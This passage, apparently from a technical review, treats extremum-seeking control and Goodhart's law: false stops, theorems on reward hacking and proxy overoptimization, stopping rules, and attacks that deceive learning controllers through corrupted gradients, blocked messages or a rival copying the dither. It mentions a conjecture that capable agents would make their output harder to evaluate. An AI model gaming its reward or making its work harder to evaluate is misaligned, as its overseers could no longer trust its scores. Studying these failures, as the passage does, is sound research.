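An agent can stop short in the same way if its score arrives before the consequences of its actions have settled. Suppose that an AI agent sets the price p for an online shop and its score is weekly revenue. Each customer buys 10 − p items a week. The number of customers changes slowly, and at a constant price it eventually settles at 100·(10 − p). The settled weekly revenue is then

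J(p) = 100·p·(10 − p)²,

which has its peak of about 14,800 at a price of 3.33.

The agent shows slightly higher and lower prices to random groups of customers and compares their spending within the week. Because the groups are random, the Christmas rush doesn't bias the comparison. But the number of customers has no time to change, so the comparison measures only how much current customers spend. That spending is highest at a price of 5, so the agent stops there. Revenue settles at 12,500, about 16% below its maximum.

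The agent's score is revenue, and lowering the price would raise revenue. So when a score stops improving, the agent may not have reached a peak, even of the proxy.

Slower tests help less than one might hope. If the number of customers has a time constant of τ weeks and the price follows a sinusoidal dither of frequency ω, the phase condition puts the resting price at

p = 10/(2 + c), with c = 1/(1 + ω²τ²).

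With a time constant of 20 weeks, the search still stops at 4 instead of 3.33 even when each dither cycle takes almost two and a half years. A dither this slow removes most of the revenue loss, but few shops would run the experiment.

Training on short, separate tasks mostly avoids this, because each attempt's score depends only on that attempt. If a grader marks an answer immediately and its bad effects appear a year later, training can still reach the peak of the grader's marks. The late effects are missing from J, which is a gap between proxy and target rather than a false stop. The shop's problem affects agents whose past actions keep changing their later scores, such as a recommender system that wears out its audience.

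### Telling a false stop from a peak

The ripple in the output gives a first indication of whether the loop has settled at a true peak. At a true peak with a slow dither, the output dips twice per cycle, as it did in Chioua and colleagues' tank at 0.05 cycles per hour. At 3.16 cycles per hour, where the loop rested far from the optimum, the output rose and fell once per cycle, a quarter-cycle out of step with the input. A once-per-cycle ripple is only a warning, since a loop resting near a true peak can show some of it too. With a very small dither, the double dip may also be too faint to see.

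Changing the dither frequency distinguishes the two resting points more clearly. Lowering it from 0.4 to 0.3 in the tubular reactor moves the near-optimal resting point by about 1%, from 0.238 to 0.241, and the false one by about 25%, from 0.063 to 0.047.

The most direct test of whether a resting point is an optimum is to stop learning, hold the input slightly to one side, and wait for the output to settle. At the false stop in the reactor, a 10% increase in flow raises the settled concentration of B from 0.745 to 0.766. At the near-optimal point, a 10% change in either direction lowers it.

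How long to wait before judging a change depends on the slowest consequence that matters. If the shop cuts its price from 5 to 4.5, revenue in the first week falls by 1%, to 12,375. Once the number of customers has adjusted, revenue is 13,600, about 9% higher than before the cut. That adjustment takes 60 weeks by Skogestad's rule of three time constants. Anyone who checked in the first two weeks would see a loss and might put the price back up. Even after a month, the gain would be less than 1%.

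## 2018 to 2024: mathematical results on when climbing a proxy helps

Even a loop that climbs all the way to the peak of J helps the designer only if T rises along the way. With several inputs, the slope of J becomes the gradient ∇J, an arrow that points in the direction of steepest increase. The averaged loop moves along that arrow at speed k·|∇J|, so the intended target changes at the rate

dT/dt = k·|∇T|·|∇J|·cos φ,

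where φ is the angle between the gradients of T and J. The cosine is positive below 90 degrees and negative above, so T rises exactly while the two gradients make an angle of less than 90 degrees. With a single input the angle can only be 0 or 180 degrees, and the rule reduces to whether the two slopes have the same sign.

### Three climbs

In the running example, T(θ) = −θ² and J(θ) = −θ² + θ, and the slopes disagree only between 0 and 0.5. With k = 0.05, a loop that starts at −2 follows

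θ̂(t) = 0.5 − 2.5·exp(−0.1t).

The loop crosses the intended peak at about time 16, when T has risen from −4 to 0. T then falls to −0.25, still far better than its starting value. A loop that starts at 0.1 moves away from the intended peak from the beginning, so T only gets worse.

A proxy may also have no peak. If J(θ) = θ, the slope is always 1, so the estimate increases at a constant rate of 0.05 for as long as the loop runs.

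| Time | T from −2 | T from 0.1 | T from −2 with J(θ) = θ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −4 | −0.01 | −4 |
| 16 | 0 | −0.18 | −1.44 |
| 40 | −0.21 | −0.24 | 0 |
| 80 | −0.25 | −0.25 | −4 |
| 200 | −0.25 | −0.25 | −64 |

To the left of 0, both proxies rise whenever T does. Someone who tested them only there would have no reason to expect that one leads to a small loss and the other to an unlimited one.

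The measurement error in the running example, J − T = θ, has a slope of 1 everywhere. Far from 0, the slope of T is much larger, so it determines which way the loop moves. The slope of T shrinks to zero as θ approaches 0, so the slope of the error determines the direction there. If a proxy's error has any nonzero slope at T's peak, the loop will move away from the peak. This is why climbing a proxy tends to help a system that is doing badly and harm one that is already doing well.

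Agents that choose at random follow a statistical version of the angle rule. Suppose an agent gives each outcome a weight of exp(λs), where s is the outcome's proxy score, and training gradually increases λ. The derivative of the average true value with respect to λ is the covariance between true value and score under the agent's current probabilities. *Murphys Laws of AI Alignment* (2025) uses this to state that the true value stalls or falls as the proxy improves when this covariance has reached zero or turned negative.

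If three answers have scores of 0, 1 and 2 and true values of 0, 1 and 0.5, an agent that picks evenly among them gets an average true value of 0.5. As λ grows, this average rises to 0.577, then falls back toward 0.5 as the agent gets closer to always giving the highest-scoring answer.

Other shapes are possible. A constant error, like the offset in Luxat's current readings, does no harm. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) makes the same point. It also reports that Khalaf and colleagues (2025) found several patterns for methods that select among a model's outputs, including steady improvement, immediate decline, and a decline followed by improvement. The parabolas alone produce a steady improvement when starting from 1, a rise and fall from −2, and an immediate decline from 0.1.

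### Four mechanisms

The angle rule doesn't explain why the two gradients come apart. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, sorted the causes into four kinds:

- **Regressional.** The proxy is the goal plus random noise. Choosing a high score then also chooses lucky noise. If the goal and the noise have normal distributions with the same spread, a candidate who scores 10 points above average is on average only 5 points better.
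- **Extremal.** The proxy tracked the goal under the conditions where people observed it, but selection pushes the system outside them. An anemometer may read too low in winds above its design limit, for instance, so its readings no longer predict damage.
- **Causal.** The action itself breaks the link. Wind speed predicts a good site for windmills, but a large number of windmills changes the wind.
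- **Adversarial.** Somebody else responds to the measure. In the (possibly legendary) case of colonial India, a bounty on dead cobras led people to breed cobras.

Manheim and Garrabrant illustrate these four categories with toy models but prove no theorem about how much is lost. The regressional kind is the mildest, because in their model a higher score still predicts a better result.

The strength of the Goodhart effect depends on the distribution of the errors, meaning the differences between the proxy and the goal. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) found only a weak effect when the errors have a normal distribution. If extreme errors are common enough, and more common than extreme values of the goal, the highest proxy scores come mostly from errors. Among those scores, a higher score can predict a worse result.

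That analysis assumed that errors are independent of the goal. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, dropped the assumption. Let the goal and error have normal distributions with variances a and b and covariance c. Among candidates whose score exceeds a high threshold m, the average goal is then about

m·(a + c)/(a + b + 2c).

The requirement that a > b guarantees that a + c is positive, so the goal keeps rising with the threshold. If a + c were negative, the proxy would be negatively correlated with the goal from the start, and an ordinary check would probably detect this.

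The outcome is worse in the paper's heavy-tailed example, where the goal has an exponential distribution and large errors are more likely when the goal is small. As the threshold m rises, the average goal falls towards zero in proportion to 1/m^(b−1), where b is here larger when extreme errors are rarer. The paper concludes that the goal collapses faster when the error has a lighter tail. This is true at a given threshold, but the share of candidates who pass shrinks at the same rate. When selection is extreme enough, taking the same top fraction of candidates, such as one in a million, therefore leaves the same average goal whatever the value of b.

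All these results concern selecting the highest-scoring candidates from a fixed pool. An extremum seeker averages out noise that is unrelated to its dither, so the regressional effect affects it less than an error that changes with θ.

### Attributes that the proxy leaves out

Designers often measure only some of what they care about. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020), Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved how bad the result can get. In their model, the state of the world consists of L attributes, and people prefer more of each. A constraint, such as limited time or money, prevents all the attributes from rising together. Each attribute has a minimum value. A robot maximizes a proxy that includes only some of the attributes, subject to the constraint.

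Their example is a recommender system with four attributes: ad revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being. Human utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. The proxy includes only ad revenue and engagement quality. Suppose these two start at 1 each, the other two start at 7 each, and the robot shifts resources evenly.

| Revenue and engagement, each | Diversity and well-being, each | Proxy | Human utility |
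|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

As the proxy rises by its last 0.14, utility falls by almost 2 units. If the robot settles into a final state, every attribute omitted from the proxy ends at its minimum, because otherwise the robot could shift a little more from that attribute to one in the proxy and score higher.

The loss here is limited because no attribute falls below zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem gives conditions under which the loss has no limit. It requires that, for every utility level u, the set of feasible states with utility of at least u is closed and bounded, so a large enough change in any direction makes the world either impossible or bad. Optimizing any proxy that omits an attribute then eventually drives utility below any given level, provided that some omitted attribute can fall far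 enough.

The proof in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* extends the trade just described. Because the set of states with utility of at least u is closed and bounded, some state in it has the highest proxy value. From that state, the robot can take a little from an omitted attribute and add it to a measured one. This raises the proxy above that maximum, so the new state must lie outside the set. A robot that keeps optimizing the proxy must therefore end up with utility below u.

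Their sufficient condition relies mainly on diminishing returns. For example, suppose a measured attribute x and an omitted attribute y satisfy x + y ≤ 0, and utility is −exp(−x) − exp(−y). Along the boundary y = −x, moving from x = −1 to 0 raises utility from about −3.1 to −2, but utility then falls to about −20 at x = 3 and about −22,000 at x = 10. The proxy x rises throughout, just as J(θ) = θ did.

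This theorem is about a robot that never stops, and it assumes that measured attributes eventually compete with omitted ones. Optimizing a proxy can work well if the omitted attributes improve along with the measured ones. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) studies a similar shift of effort from unmeasured to measured qualities. It adds a conjecture that a capable enough agent would also make its output harder to evaluate, which would increase the number of unmeasured qualities.

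Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that optimizing a proxy can help in two cases. If the robot holds every omitted attribute constant, a suitable proxy equals true utility, so raising one raises the other. If the robot wastes nothing, the designer can instead measure whichever attributes currently matter most and update the choice as the robot works. In the recommender example, those are revenue and engagement until all four attributes reach 5, the best possible state. The designer needs to know only how much each attribute matters in the current state, but has to revise the proxy faster than the robot changes the world.

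### When two rewards never disagree

Skalse, Howe and colleagues showed in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) that there are almost no imperfect proxies that are safe to optimize without limit. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. Skalse and colleagues call two reward functions hackable if the functions rank some pair of policies in opposite orders, and unhackable otherwise.

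Whether climbing a proxy helps can depend on which parts of the goal the proxy covers. Suppose a person values a clean attic, bedroom and kitchen equally, but rewards a cleaning robot only for the attic and bedroom. This proxy is unhackable, because a plan that cleans more of the rewarded rooms never cleans fewer rooms overall. If the reward covers only the attic, the proxy is hackable, because the robot prefers cleaning just the attic to cleaning both the bedroom and kitchen, while the person prefers the reverse.

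In these plans, the robot either takes an action or doesn't. Once it can also vary its probabilities freely, an imperfect proxy can no longer be safe. The theorem applies when the set of policies contains an open set, meaning a region in which every action probability can vary a little independently. Two unhackable rewards must then rank all policies identically, unless one of the rewards gives every policy the same value.

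The angle rule shows why. A policy's expected reward is the sum, over situations and actions, of the reward times how often the policy takes that action in that situation, with later visits counting for less. Each reward function is therefore a fixed arrow in the space of visit counts. If two arrows of length 1, R₁ and R₂, make an angle φ greater than zero, a step in the direction R₁ − R₂ changes the first reward in proportion to 1 − cos φ and the second in proportion to cos φ − 1, so the first rises and the second falls. Inside an open set, a small enough step in that direction is always possible.

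Restricting attention to nearly optimal or nearly deterministic policies doesn't help, because those sets also contain open sets. A finite set of policies is different because, as the designer gradually rotates the true reward's arrow, two policies that the true reward ranked differently become tied before they change places. At the tie, the rotated reward ranks those two policies equally and hasn't reversed the order of any pair.

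*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects the original version of the finite result by adding the condition that the policies' visit counts must not all lie on one line. With only two policies, for example, if one has a higher true reward, a proxy can score that policy higher, lower or the same as the other. None of these proxies is at once useful, safe and different from the true reward.

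Skalse and colleagues consider learned rewards almost certainly hackable, but the theorem may not apply to large language models. A neural network has far fewer parameters than there are possible texts, so it cannot vary all its action probabilities independently, and the policies it can represent need not contain an open set. The theorem does not cover policy sets without an open set, and Skalse and colleagues give examples of such sets where its conclusion holds and others where it fails.

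The definition is also very strict, as they acknowledge. It counts any reversal, even between policies that no training run would visit. Other definitions of the problem give different verdicts on the climb from −2:

- By the standard of Skalse and colleagues the proxy is hackable, since J prefers 0.5 to 0 and T does not.
- *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) defines overoptimization as the stage at which more proxy reward means less true reward. This begins at about time 16.
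- A definition by Laidlaw and colleagues, which *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) sets out, requires the optimized policy to do worse than a reference policy. With the starting point as the reference, −0.25 is better than −4, so this climb passes.

The comparison with the starting point is the most useful of the three for deciding whether to run the loop. Deciding when to stop it requires knowing the turning point.

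### Where the climb turns

In 2024, Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues worked out the geometry of that turning point in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*. They use the same space of visit counts, in which the possible policies fill a polytope, a solid with flat faces. The true reward and the proxy are fixed arrows in this space. Inside the polytope, the climb runs parallel to the proxy's arrow, so the true reward rises if the two arrows are less than 90 degrees apart.

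When the climb reaches a face, it slides along it, and its new direction may be more than 90 degrees from the true reward. Suppose, in two dimensions, that the true reward points straight up and the proxy points to the right, 30 degrees above the horizontal. They are 60 degrees apart, so each unit of distance in the interior raises the proxy by 1 and the true reward by 0.5. If the climb then meets an edge that slopes down to the right at 20 degrees, each further unit raises the proxy by 0.64 but lowers the true reward by 0.34. If the edge sloped up instead, both would keep rising.

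The same proxy can be harmless in one environment and harmful in another. The climb may also reach many faces in turn. At each one, the proxy gain per unit of distance shrinks and the true reward becomes more likely to fall.

Karwowski and colleagues tested how often optimizing a proxy eventually lowers the true reward in small artificial environments, including grids of up to 14 by 14 squares, decision trees and random networks of up to 512 states. They drew pairs of random rewards and made a series of proxies by blending each pair in different proportions. In 19.3% of the experiments, the true reward fell at some point with further optimization. This figure depends on the environments and on how they drew the rewards, so it doesn't estimate the rate in real systems, but it shows that a fall is neither rare nor inevitable.

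A small angle between the proxy and the true reward makes a fall in true reward less likely, but a serious fall is still possible. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) constructs a case in which reaching the real goal gives a large reward M, after which the agent has to spend a very long time elsewhere. A slightly wrong proxy also gives a reward of M/20 for being in a state that is only useful as a step toward the goal. Staying in that state then gives a higher average proxy reward than pursuing the goal, so the agent never leaves.

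### A stopping rule

Suppose that the designer doesn't know the true reward but knows that its angle to the proxy is at most θ_max. A step that makes an angle ψ with the proxy is certain to raise the true reward only if ψ + θ_max is less than 90 degrees. If the sum is larger, some reward within the permitted angle would fall. The proxy gain per unit of distance is |R₁|·cos ψ, so Karwowski and colleagues' rule is to stop as soon as

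proxy gain ÷ distance moved < |R₁|·sin θ_max.

Here R₁ is the part of the proxy's arrow that can affect the ranking of policies. If the gains shrink steadily, as they do in steepest ascent, this stopping point provably has the highest guaranteed true reward of any point on the path.

In the two-dimensional example, θ_max is 60 degrees and the threshold is 0.87. The proxy gain along the downward edge is 0.64, which is below the threshold, so the rule stops the climb at the corner, before the true reward falls. If the edge had instead pointed 70 degrees above the horizontal, the proxy gain would be 0.77, still below the threshold, and the rule would stop the climb even though continuing would raise the true reward by 0.94 per unit.

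With the correct angle, the rule prevented a fall in every experiment, but it lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the size and type of environment. The loss was smaller when the proxy was close to the true reward. Karwowski and colleagues recommend the rule mainly where avoiding a fall is essential.

### How much a safe proxy must contain

Better proxies would reduce the need to stop early. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, ask how much information a proxy must contain if a very capable agent will optimize it fully. They call the result catastrophic if it falls below a certain threshold, which is no higher than what an agent would achieve if it knew nothing about the world or the designer's wishes.

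The proof for a simple case divides all outcomes at random into L groups, and the agent can bring about the outcomes in only one of them. The designer must choose the proxy without knowing which group that is, so the proxy must rank a safe outcome highest in every group. Information about one group doesn't help with another, so if each group needs D bits, the whole proxy needs at least L·D. The general theorem replaces 1/L with the probability that a capable agent can bring about the most achievable outcome.

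This bound depends on numbers that nobody has measured. If the threshold is 0.5 and the figure for optimizing an unrelated reward is 0.001, D is about 4 bits. If L is a million, the bound is then only half a megabyte. Marklund and colleagues suggest millions or billions of terabytes for a coding agent, because they assume that describing even one outcome takes terabytes.

The assumption that outcomes are unrelated matters just as much. People can judge most outcomes from a few broad features, such as whether the power grid works. Marklund and colleagues allow for groups of similar outcomes, but keep the bound large by assuming that similar outcomes are possible or impossible together. A broad category like "the grid works" surely contains something a capable agent could achieve, in which case the bound could be small.

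They also prove a more hopeful result, which they call Goldilocks' Law. However few bits the designer can supply, some proxy and a limited amount of optimization will together beat the ignorant agent, as long as some of the best ignorant policies turn out better than others. The covariance rule explains why. If score and true value are positively correlated at the start, a small increase in λ must help, though the theorem doesn't give the size of that increase.

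### Limits and set values in control engineering

Control engineers also work with goals that their main measurement leaves out. They have two standard responses, and neither requires a complete score.

One approach is to constrain a second measurement from the plant. Let c(θ) be a safety margin that must stay above zero, such as the gap between a turbine's rotor speed and its limit. The controller can estimate the slopes of both J and c from the same dither by demodulating both measurements. It then climbs J, but slows down or changes direction whenever the climb would make the margin shrink faster than β·c, for some chosen rate β. The allowed rate of shrinkage therefore approaches zero as the margin does.

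In the running example, suppose an engineer knows only that inputs above 0.2 cause trouble, so c = 0.2 − θ. The loop that starts at −2 now ends at 0.2 instead of 0.5, and T ends at −0.04 instead of −0.25. With the proxy J(θ) = θ, which has no peak, T also ends at −0.04 instead of falling without limit. A dither of 0.1 would still carry the actual input up to 0.3, so the engineer should stop the estimate at 0.1.

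The limit has to restrict the right quantity. In the example with diminishing returns, keeping the omitted attribute y above −1 prevents utility from falling below −3.1, but only if someone has thought of y and installed a sensor for it. A badly placed limit can be worse than no limit at all. If it were at −1, the loop would stop there with T at −1.

The other response is to hold a measurement at a set value instead of maximizing it. *Extremum Seeking Control and Its Application to Process and Reaction Systems* (Dochain, Perrier and Guay, 2009) explains that self-optimizing control looks for variables that give nearly optimal operation when held constant. The wind turbine that stays at its clean-blade tip-speed ratio is an example. It adjusts to every change in the wind without searching, and produces a little less power when its blades are dirty in return for a slower rotor.

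How much output a controller loses when the process changes depends on which variable it holds constant. Dochain and colleagues describe a bioreactor in which microbes turn a nutrient into a product. The controller sets how fast fresh feed flows through. With the values in their simulation, the best nutrient level is 1.23 and the best flow rate is 0.86. Suppose the microbes change and need 2.5 times as much nutrient to grow at half their maximum rate. Calculating from their equations, we find that a controller that still holds the old nutrient level loses 2.9% of the achievable output, and one that holds the old flow rate loses 7.1%.

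Holding a variable at a fixed value can work even if the variable is a poor measure of success, because the controller never pushes it to an extreme. But the engineer must know roughly where the optimum is. In the running example, holding the input at any value within 0.5 of zero gives a better T than climbing J to its peak, but climbing is better if the engineer's best guess is off by 2.

### Whether stopping requires knowing the target

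An obvious objection to early stopping is that a designer who knew when T was about to fall would hardly need a proxy. Karwowski and colleagues' rule does require the angle θ_max, which the designer can't determine from the proxy. If the true angle is larger than the designer assumed, the rule may in the worst case do no better than unlimited optimization.

But a bound is much less than full knowledge of T. For a single input, the counterpart of the angle is a limit B on how far the slope of J can differ from the slope of T. While the slope of J is larger than B, T must be rising, so the loop can safely continue. In the running example the true difference is 1. Starting from −2, different values of B give these results:

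| Assumed limit B | Loop stops at | T |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | −0.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | −0.06 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | −0.5 | −0.25 |
| 3 | −1 | −1 |

With the correct limit, the loop stops exactly at the intended peak. If the limit is too low, the guarantee no longer holds, but the result is still better than never stopping. A limit twice as high as it should be does as badly as having no stopping rule. The method fails when J(θ) = θ because the slope of J is constant, so the loop either stops immediately or never stops.

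If measuring T is possible but expensive, a designer can still measure it occasionally. Karwowski and colleagues suggest using such measurements, for example expert judgements, to estimate the angle. A simpler method is to check T during the climb. For a climb starting from −2, checks every 5 units of time give T values of −4, −1.03, −0.18, −0.003 and −0.03. The fifth value is the first to fall, so the designer returns to the fourth setting. Five readings of T are enough to decide when to stop climbing J, though far too few to climb T itself with a dither.

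Language-model trainers commonly use a softer version of early stopping, a penalty for moving away from the original model. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that the result gets further from the ideal as the error in the reward grows and as the penalty weakens. Choosing the penalty's strength therefore requires some idea of the error, so the same objection applies.

How precise the checks must be depends on the shape of T. With errors of about 0.1 in each reading, the designer in the running example might not notice a fall until time 30, when T has dropped to −0.14. T is almost flat around a smooth peak, so checking late loses little reward there. At the corner of a polytope, the true reward can start to fall at its full rate immediately, so checking late loses more.

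## 2021 to 2026: measurement errors that follow the probe

The proxies in the previous section were fixed functions of the input. A reading can also be wrong because of a fault, a lost message or someone's interference. Whether such an error misleads an extremum seeker depends mostly on how it correlates with the dither.

### What demodulation does to an error

Write the reading as the intended target plus an error, y = T(θ) + n(t). For a small dither, demodulation then gives an average slope estimate of

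T′(θ̂) + (2/a) × the average of n(t)·sin(ωt).

Constant errors of any size, random noise, and oscillations at other frequencies all average to zero in the gradient estimate, and the high-pass filter removes slow outside drift. But an error that oscillates in step with the dither, n = b·sin(ωt), adds b/a to the estimate. On a parabola, the loop then settles where −h·e + b/a = 0, at a distance of b/(ah) from the peak.

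The dither makes the input oscillate, so any measurement error that depends on the input oscillates too. If the error has slope E′ and the dither has amplitude a, the error's ripple has amplitude a·E′ and adds E′ to the slope estimate. This is the same fixed gap between J and T described earlier.

For the target T(θ) = −θ², which has its peak at 0 and a curvature of 2, different errors give these resting points:

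| Error in the reading | Resting point with a = 0.1 | Resting point with a = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Constant error of 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Oscillation of 0.1 at three times the dither frequency | 0 | 0 |
| Oscillation of 0.1, a quarter-cycle out of step with the dither | 0 | 0 |
| Error equal to θ, as in J(θ) = −θ² + θ | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Oscillation of 0.1 in step with the dither | 0.5 | 1 |

With a dither of 0.1, the error θ and the in-step oscillation produce the same ripple in the reading. Halving the dither halves the ripple from the error θ, so the resting point does not move. The in-step oscillation keeps its size because it comes from outside the loop, so its effect on the slope estimate doubles.

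### Corrupting the slope estimate

The first study of attacks on extremum seekers, *Extremum Seeking Under Persistent Gradient Deception* (Galarza-Jimenez, Poveda and colleagues, 2021), considers an attacker who corrupts the slope estimate rather than the measurement. The attacker multiplies the estimate by a number q for part of the time. With q = 0 the controller gets no direction, and with q = −1 it moves the wrong way.

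On a parabola, the distance to the peak normally shrinks at rate kh, and during a full reversal it grows at the same rate. If the attacker reverses the estimate for a share s of the time, the net rate of shrinkage is kh(1 − 2s). With k = 0.05 and h = 2, cutting the error by a factor of 2.72 takes 10 time units without reversals and 25 when the estimate is reversed 30% of the time. At 50% the loop makes no net progress, and above 50% it moves away from the peak.

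Their theorem covers signals whose curvature varies between a lowest value κ and a highest value ℓ. An ordinary gradient-following loop still converges if

s < 1/(1 + |q|·ℓ/κ),

where |q| is the size of the largest multiplier. If the highest curvature is ten times the lowest, the guarantee covers full reversals for up to 9% of the time. A Newton-like controller, which divides the slope by the curvature, tolerates them for just under half the time whatever the ratio. For an accelerated controller, which uses momentum to converge faster, one of the cases they work out gives a guarantee of only about 2% at best. These conditions are sufficient, so the accelerated controller may survive more than that.

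In *Online Optimization of LTI Systems Under Persistent Attacks*, Galarza-Jimenez, Bianchin and colleagues (2021) studied similar attacks on a controller that calculates its gradient from known formulas instead of probing. If the plant responds instantly, the limit has the same form, with an extra penalty when the attacker switches on and off often. They show that the loop can also withstand attacks with a slower plant, provided the controller is slower still.

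None of these attacks moves the point where the loop settles, because they multiply the slope, which is zero at the peak. The loop either reaches the right point late or fails to converge, and an operator has a fair chance of noticing either problem. An error that adds to the slope is harder to spot because the loop settles normally, but at the wrong point.

### Blocked messages

An attacker can add to the slope without forging any data. In *Resilient Extremum Seeking Control for Cyber-Physical Systems Under Denial-of-Service Attacks*, Teixeira, Coutinho and colleagues (2026) considered an attacker who can only block messages between a controller and its plant. When a command fails to arrive, the plant can apply zero input or hold the last command it received.

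In their example, the controller minimizes the cost (θ − 5)², so the optimum is at 5. The dither has an amplitude of 0.1 and a frequency of 10 radians per second, the gain is 0.05, and the controller sends a command every 0.1 seconds.

Suppose that the plant replaces missing commands with zero, and that the attacker blocks every command in the positive half of the dither cycle. During that half, the cost is 25. During the negative half, the commands arrive and the cost is about (θ̂ − 5)². The controller receives all the measurements and demodulates them as usual. The positive half of a sine wave contributes 1/π to an average over the whole cycle, and the negative half contributes −1/π, so the attack adds

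(2/(πa))·(25 − (θ̂ − 5)²)

to the slope estimate. At the true optimum this is about 159, where the correct slope is zero. An engineer who halved the dither to get closer to the optimum would raise it to 318.

The extra term is zero only where (θ̂ − 5)² = 25, at θ̂ = 0 and θ̂ = 10. At either point the plant gives the same output whether or not the command arrives, so the blocking creates no difference between the two halves of the cycle. The averaged equation predicts that the loop goes to about 0 if the attacker blocks the positive half and to about 10 if they block the negative half. Simulations by Teixeira and colleagues showed the same result.

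Another simulation used an arbitrary pattern of blocking, limited to half of the time. The averaged equation puts the resting point at 5 if the pattern is unrelated to the dither, but the loop with zero replacement again missed the optimum. A slight accidental correlation between the pattern and the dither may be the reason, because the equation divides that correlation by the small number a. A correlation only 3% as strong as in the synchronized attack would move the resting point by about 3. Blocking each command at random with probability one half would typically produce that much correlation over two minutes.

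Holding the last value avoids the problem. On average, each successful exchange of messages removes 1% of the remaining error in this example, and a blocked exchange leaves it unchanged. The search therefore slows in proportion to the messages that still get through:

| Share of messages blocked | Time to cut the error by a factor of 2.72 |
|---|---|
| 0% | 10 seconds |
| 20% | 12.5 seconds |
| 70% | 33 seconds |
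| 90% | 100 seconds |

Teixeira and colleagues simulated the 20%, 70% and 90% cases, both with attacks of limited total duration and with random losses. The loop moved toward the optimum in every case, but more slowly as losses increased. Their theorem guarantees convergence for any share below 100%.

Their proof averages the loop's behaviour over complete dither cycles, once with messages and once without. An attacker who blocks the same half of every cycle never leaves a complete cycle with or without messages, so the proof is less convincing for synchronized attacks. A direct calculation still supports the result. The dither is passing through zero when the block begins, so the plant freezes with its input near θ̂ and its output near J(θ̂). During the other half of the cycle, the output oscillates around the same level, so that level cancels over the whole cycle and half of the true slope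 remains.

This cancellation depends on the frozen half of the cycle. If the controller paused its learning while messages were missing, it would demodulate only the other half, and its slope estimate would be wrong by about 2J/(πa).

### A rival that copies the dither

When several extremum seekers affect each other's results, one of them can deliberately create a measurement error in step with another's probe. *Deception in Nash Equilibrium Seeking* (Tang, Javed and colleagues, 2024) shows how, using the example of two competing firms from earlier work on price-setting.

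Buyers purchase 100 units in total, and each unit costs 30 to make. At prices x₁ and x₂, firm 2 sells (x₁ − x₂)/0.2 units and firm 1 sells the rest, so buyers prefer firm 1 unless it charges noticeably more. If both firms seek honestly, each with its own dither frequency, they approach the Nash equilibrium, where firm 1 charges 43.3 and firm 2 charges 36.7.

Now suppose that firm 2 learns firm 1's dither and adds a scaled copy of it to its own price:

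x₂ = x̂₂ + a·sin(ω₂t) + δ·a·sin(ω₁t)

Firm 1's profit P₁ depends on both prices. When firm 1 demodulates it at frequency ω₁, the average is therefore

∂P₁/∂x₁ + δ·∂P₁/∂x₂.

Firm 1 treats the whole sum as the effect of its own price. If δ is positive, firm 2's price goes up slightly whenever firm 1's does. Firm 1 therefore loses fewer customers during its price tests than it would lose from a lasting increase, so its controller raises the price.

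Firm 1 ends up maximizing an altered profit, which is its real profit plus δ times the integral of ∂P₁/∂x₂ over its own price (any term that firm 1 can't affect makes no difference). With s₁ for firm 1's real sales, the altered profit here is

(s₁ + 2.5δ·(x₁ − 30))·(x₁ − 30).

Firm 1 behaves as if it sold more than it does, by an amount that grows with its price. Firm 2's own slope estimate remains correct because nobody else uses its frequency. The two firms therefore settle at the equilibrium of a game in which firm 1 has the altered profit and firm 2 has its real one. The formulas by Tang and colleagues give the following results for different values of δ.

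| δ | Firm 1's price | Firm 2's price | Firm 1's profit | Firm 2's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 43.3 | 36.7 | 889 | 222 |
| 0.5 | 50 | 40 | 1,000 | 500 |
| 0.793 | 58.3 | 44.1 | 828 | 1,000 |
| 1 | 70 | 50 | 0 | 2,000 |

Firm 2 can do this without a model of the market. It sets a target profit and keeps adjusting δ in proportion to the shortfall. In the simulation, the target was 1,000 and δ settled at 0.793.

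For δ between 0 and 0.75, firm 1 also earns more than it would in the honest game. Tang and colleagues call this benevolent deception, but total demand is fixed, so the buyers pay for both firms' extra profit. The firms can earn even more if they deceive each other. In one simulation, firm 1 had a target of 1,200 and firm 2 had a target of 1,800, and they reached these targets with prices of about 70 and 56.

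Tang and colleagues also prove that firm 2 can attain any profit it chooses, with δ approaching 1.5 as the target profit grows. But firm 1 sells nothing at δ = 1, and the equations give it negative sales at larger values, so firm 2 could earn at most 2,000 in a real market.

With a dither of 0.05, firm 2's copied oscillation is only about 0.04 on a price of 44. By itself it would change firm 1's profit by less than 1%, yet it moves firm 1's price by 15. Once the prices have settled, the effects of the two oscillations on firm 1's profit cancel, so firm 1's readings have no ripple at its own frequency, just as at a true peak. Firm 1 could expose a simple copier by pausing its dither, because the ripple from firm 2's copy would then appear in firm 1's profit.

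### What the deceiver has to know

Tang and colleagues compare the dither to a cryptographic key. A seeker perturbs its action with the dither, then uses the same dither to extract a gradient estimate from its payoff. Anyone else who knows the dither can alter that estimate.

The copy must have the right frequency. A phase error of φ multiplies its effect by cos φ, so a quarter-cycle error removes the effect. The original analysis gave all players the same dither amplitude. *Deception in Oligopoly Games via Adaptive Nash Seeking Systems* (Tang, Krstic and Poveda, 2025) allows different amplitudes and any number of firms, but its deceiver must also know the victim's amplitude. This requirement is probably mild, since a wrong amplitude only rescales δ, which the deceiver tunes anyway.

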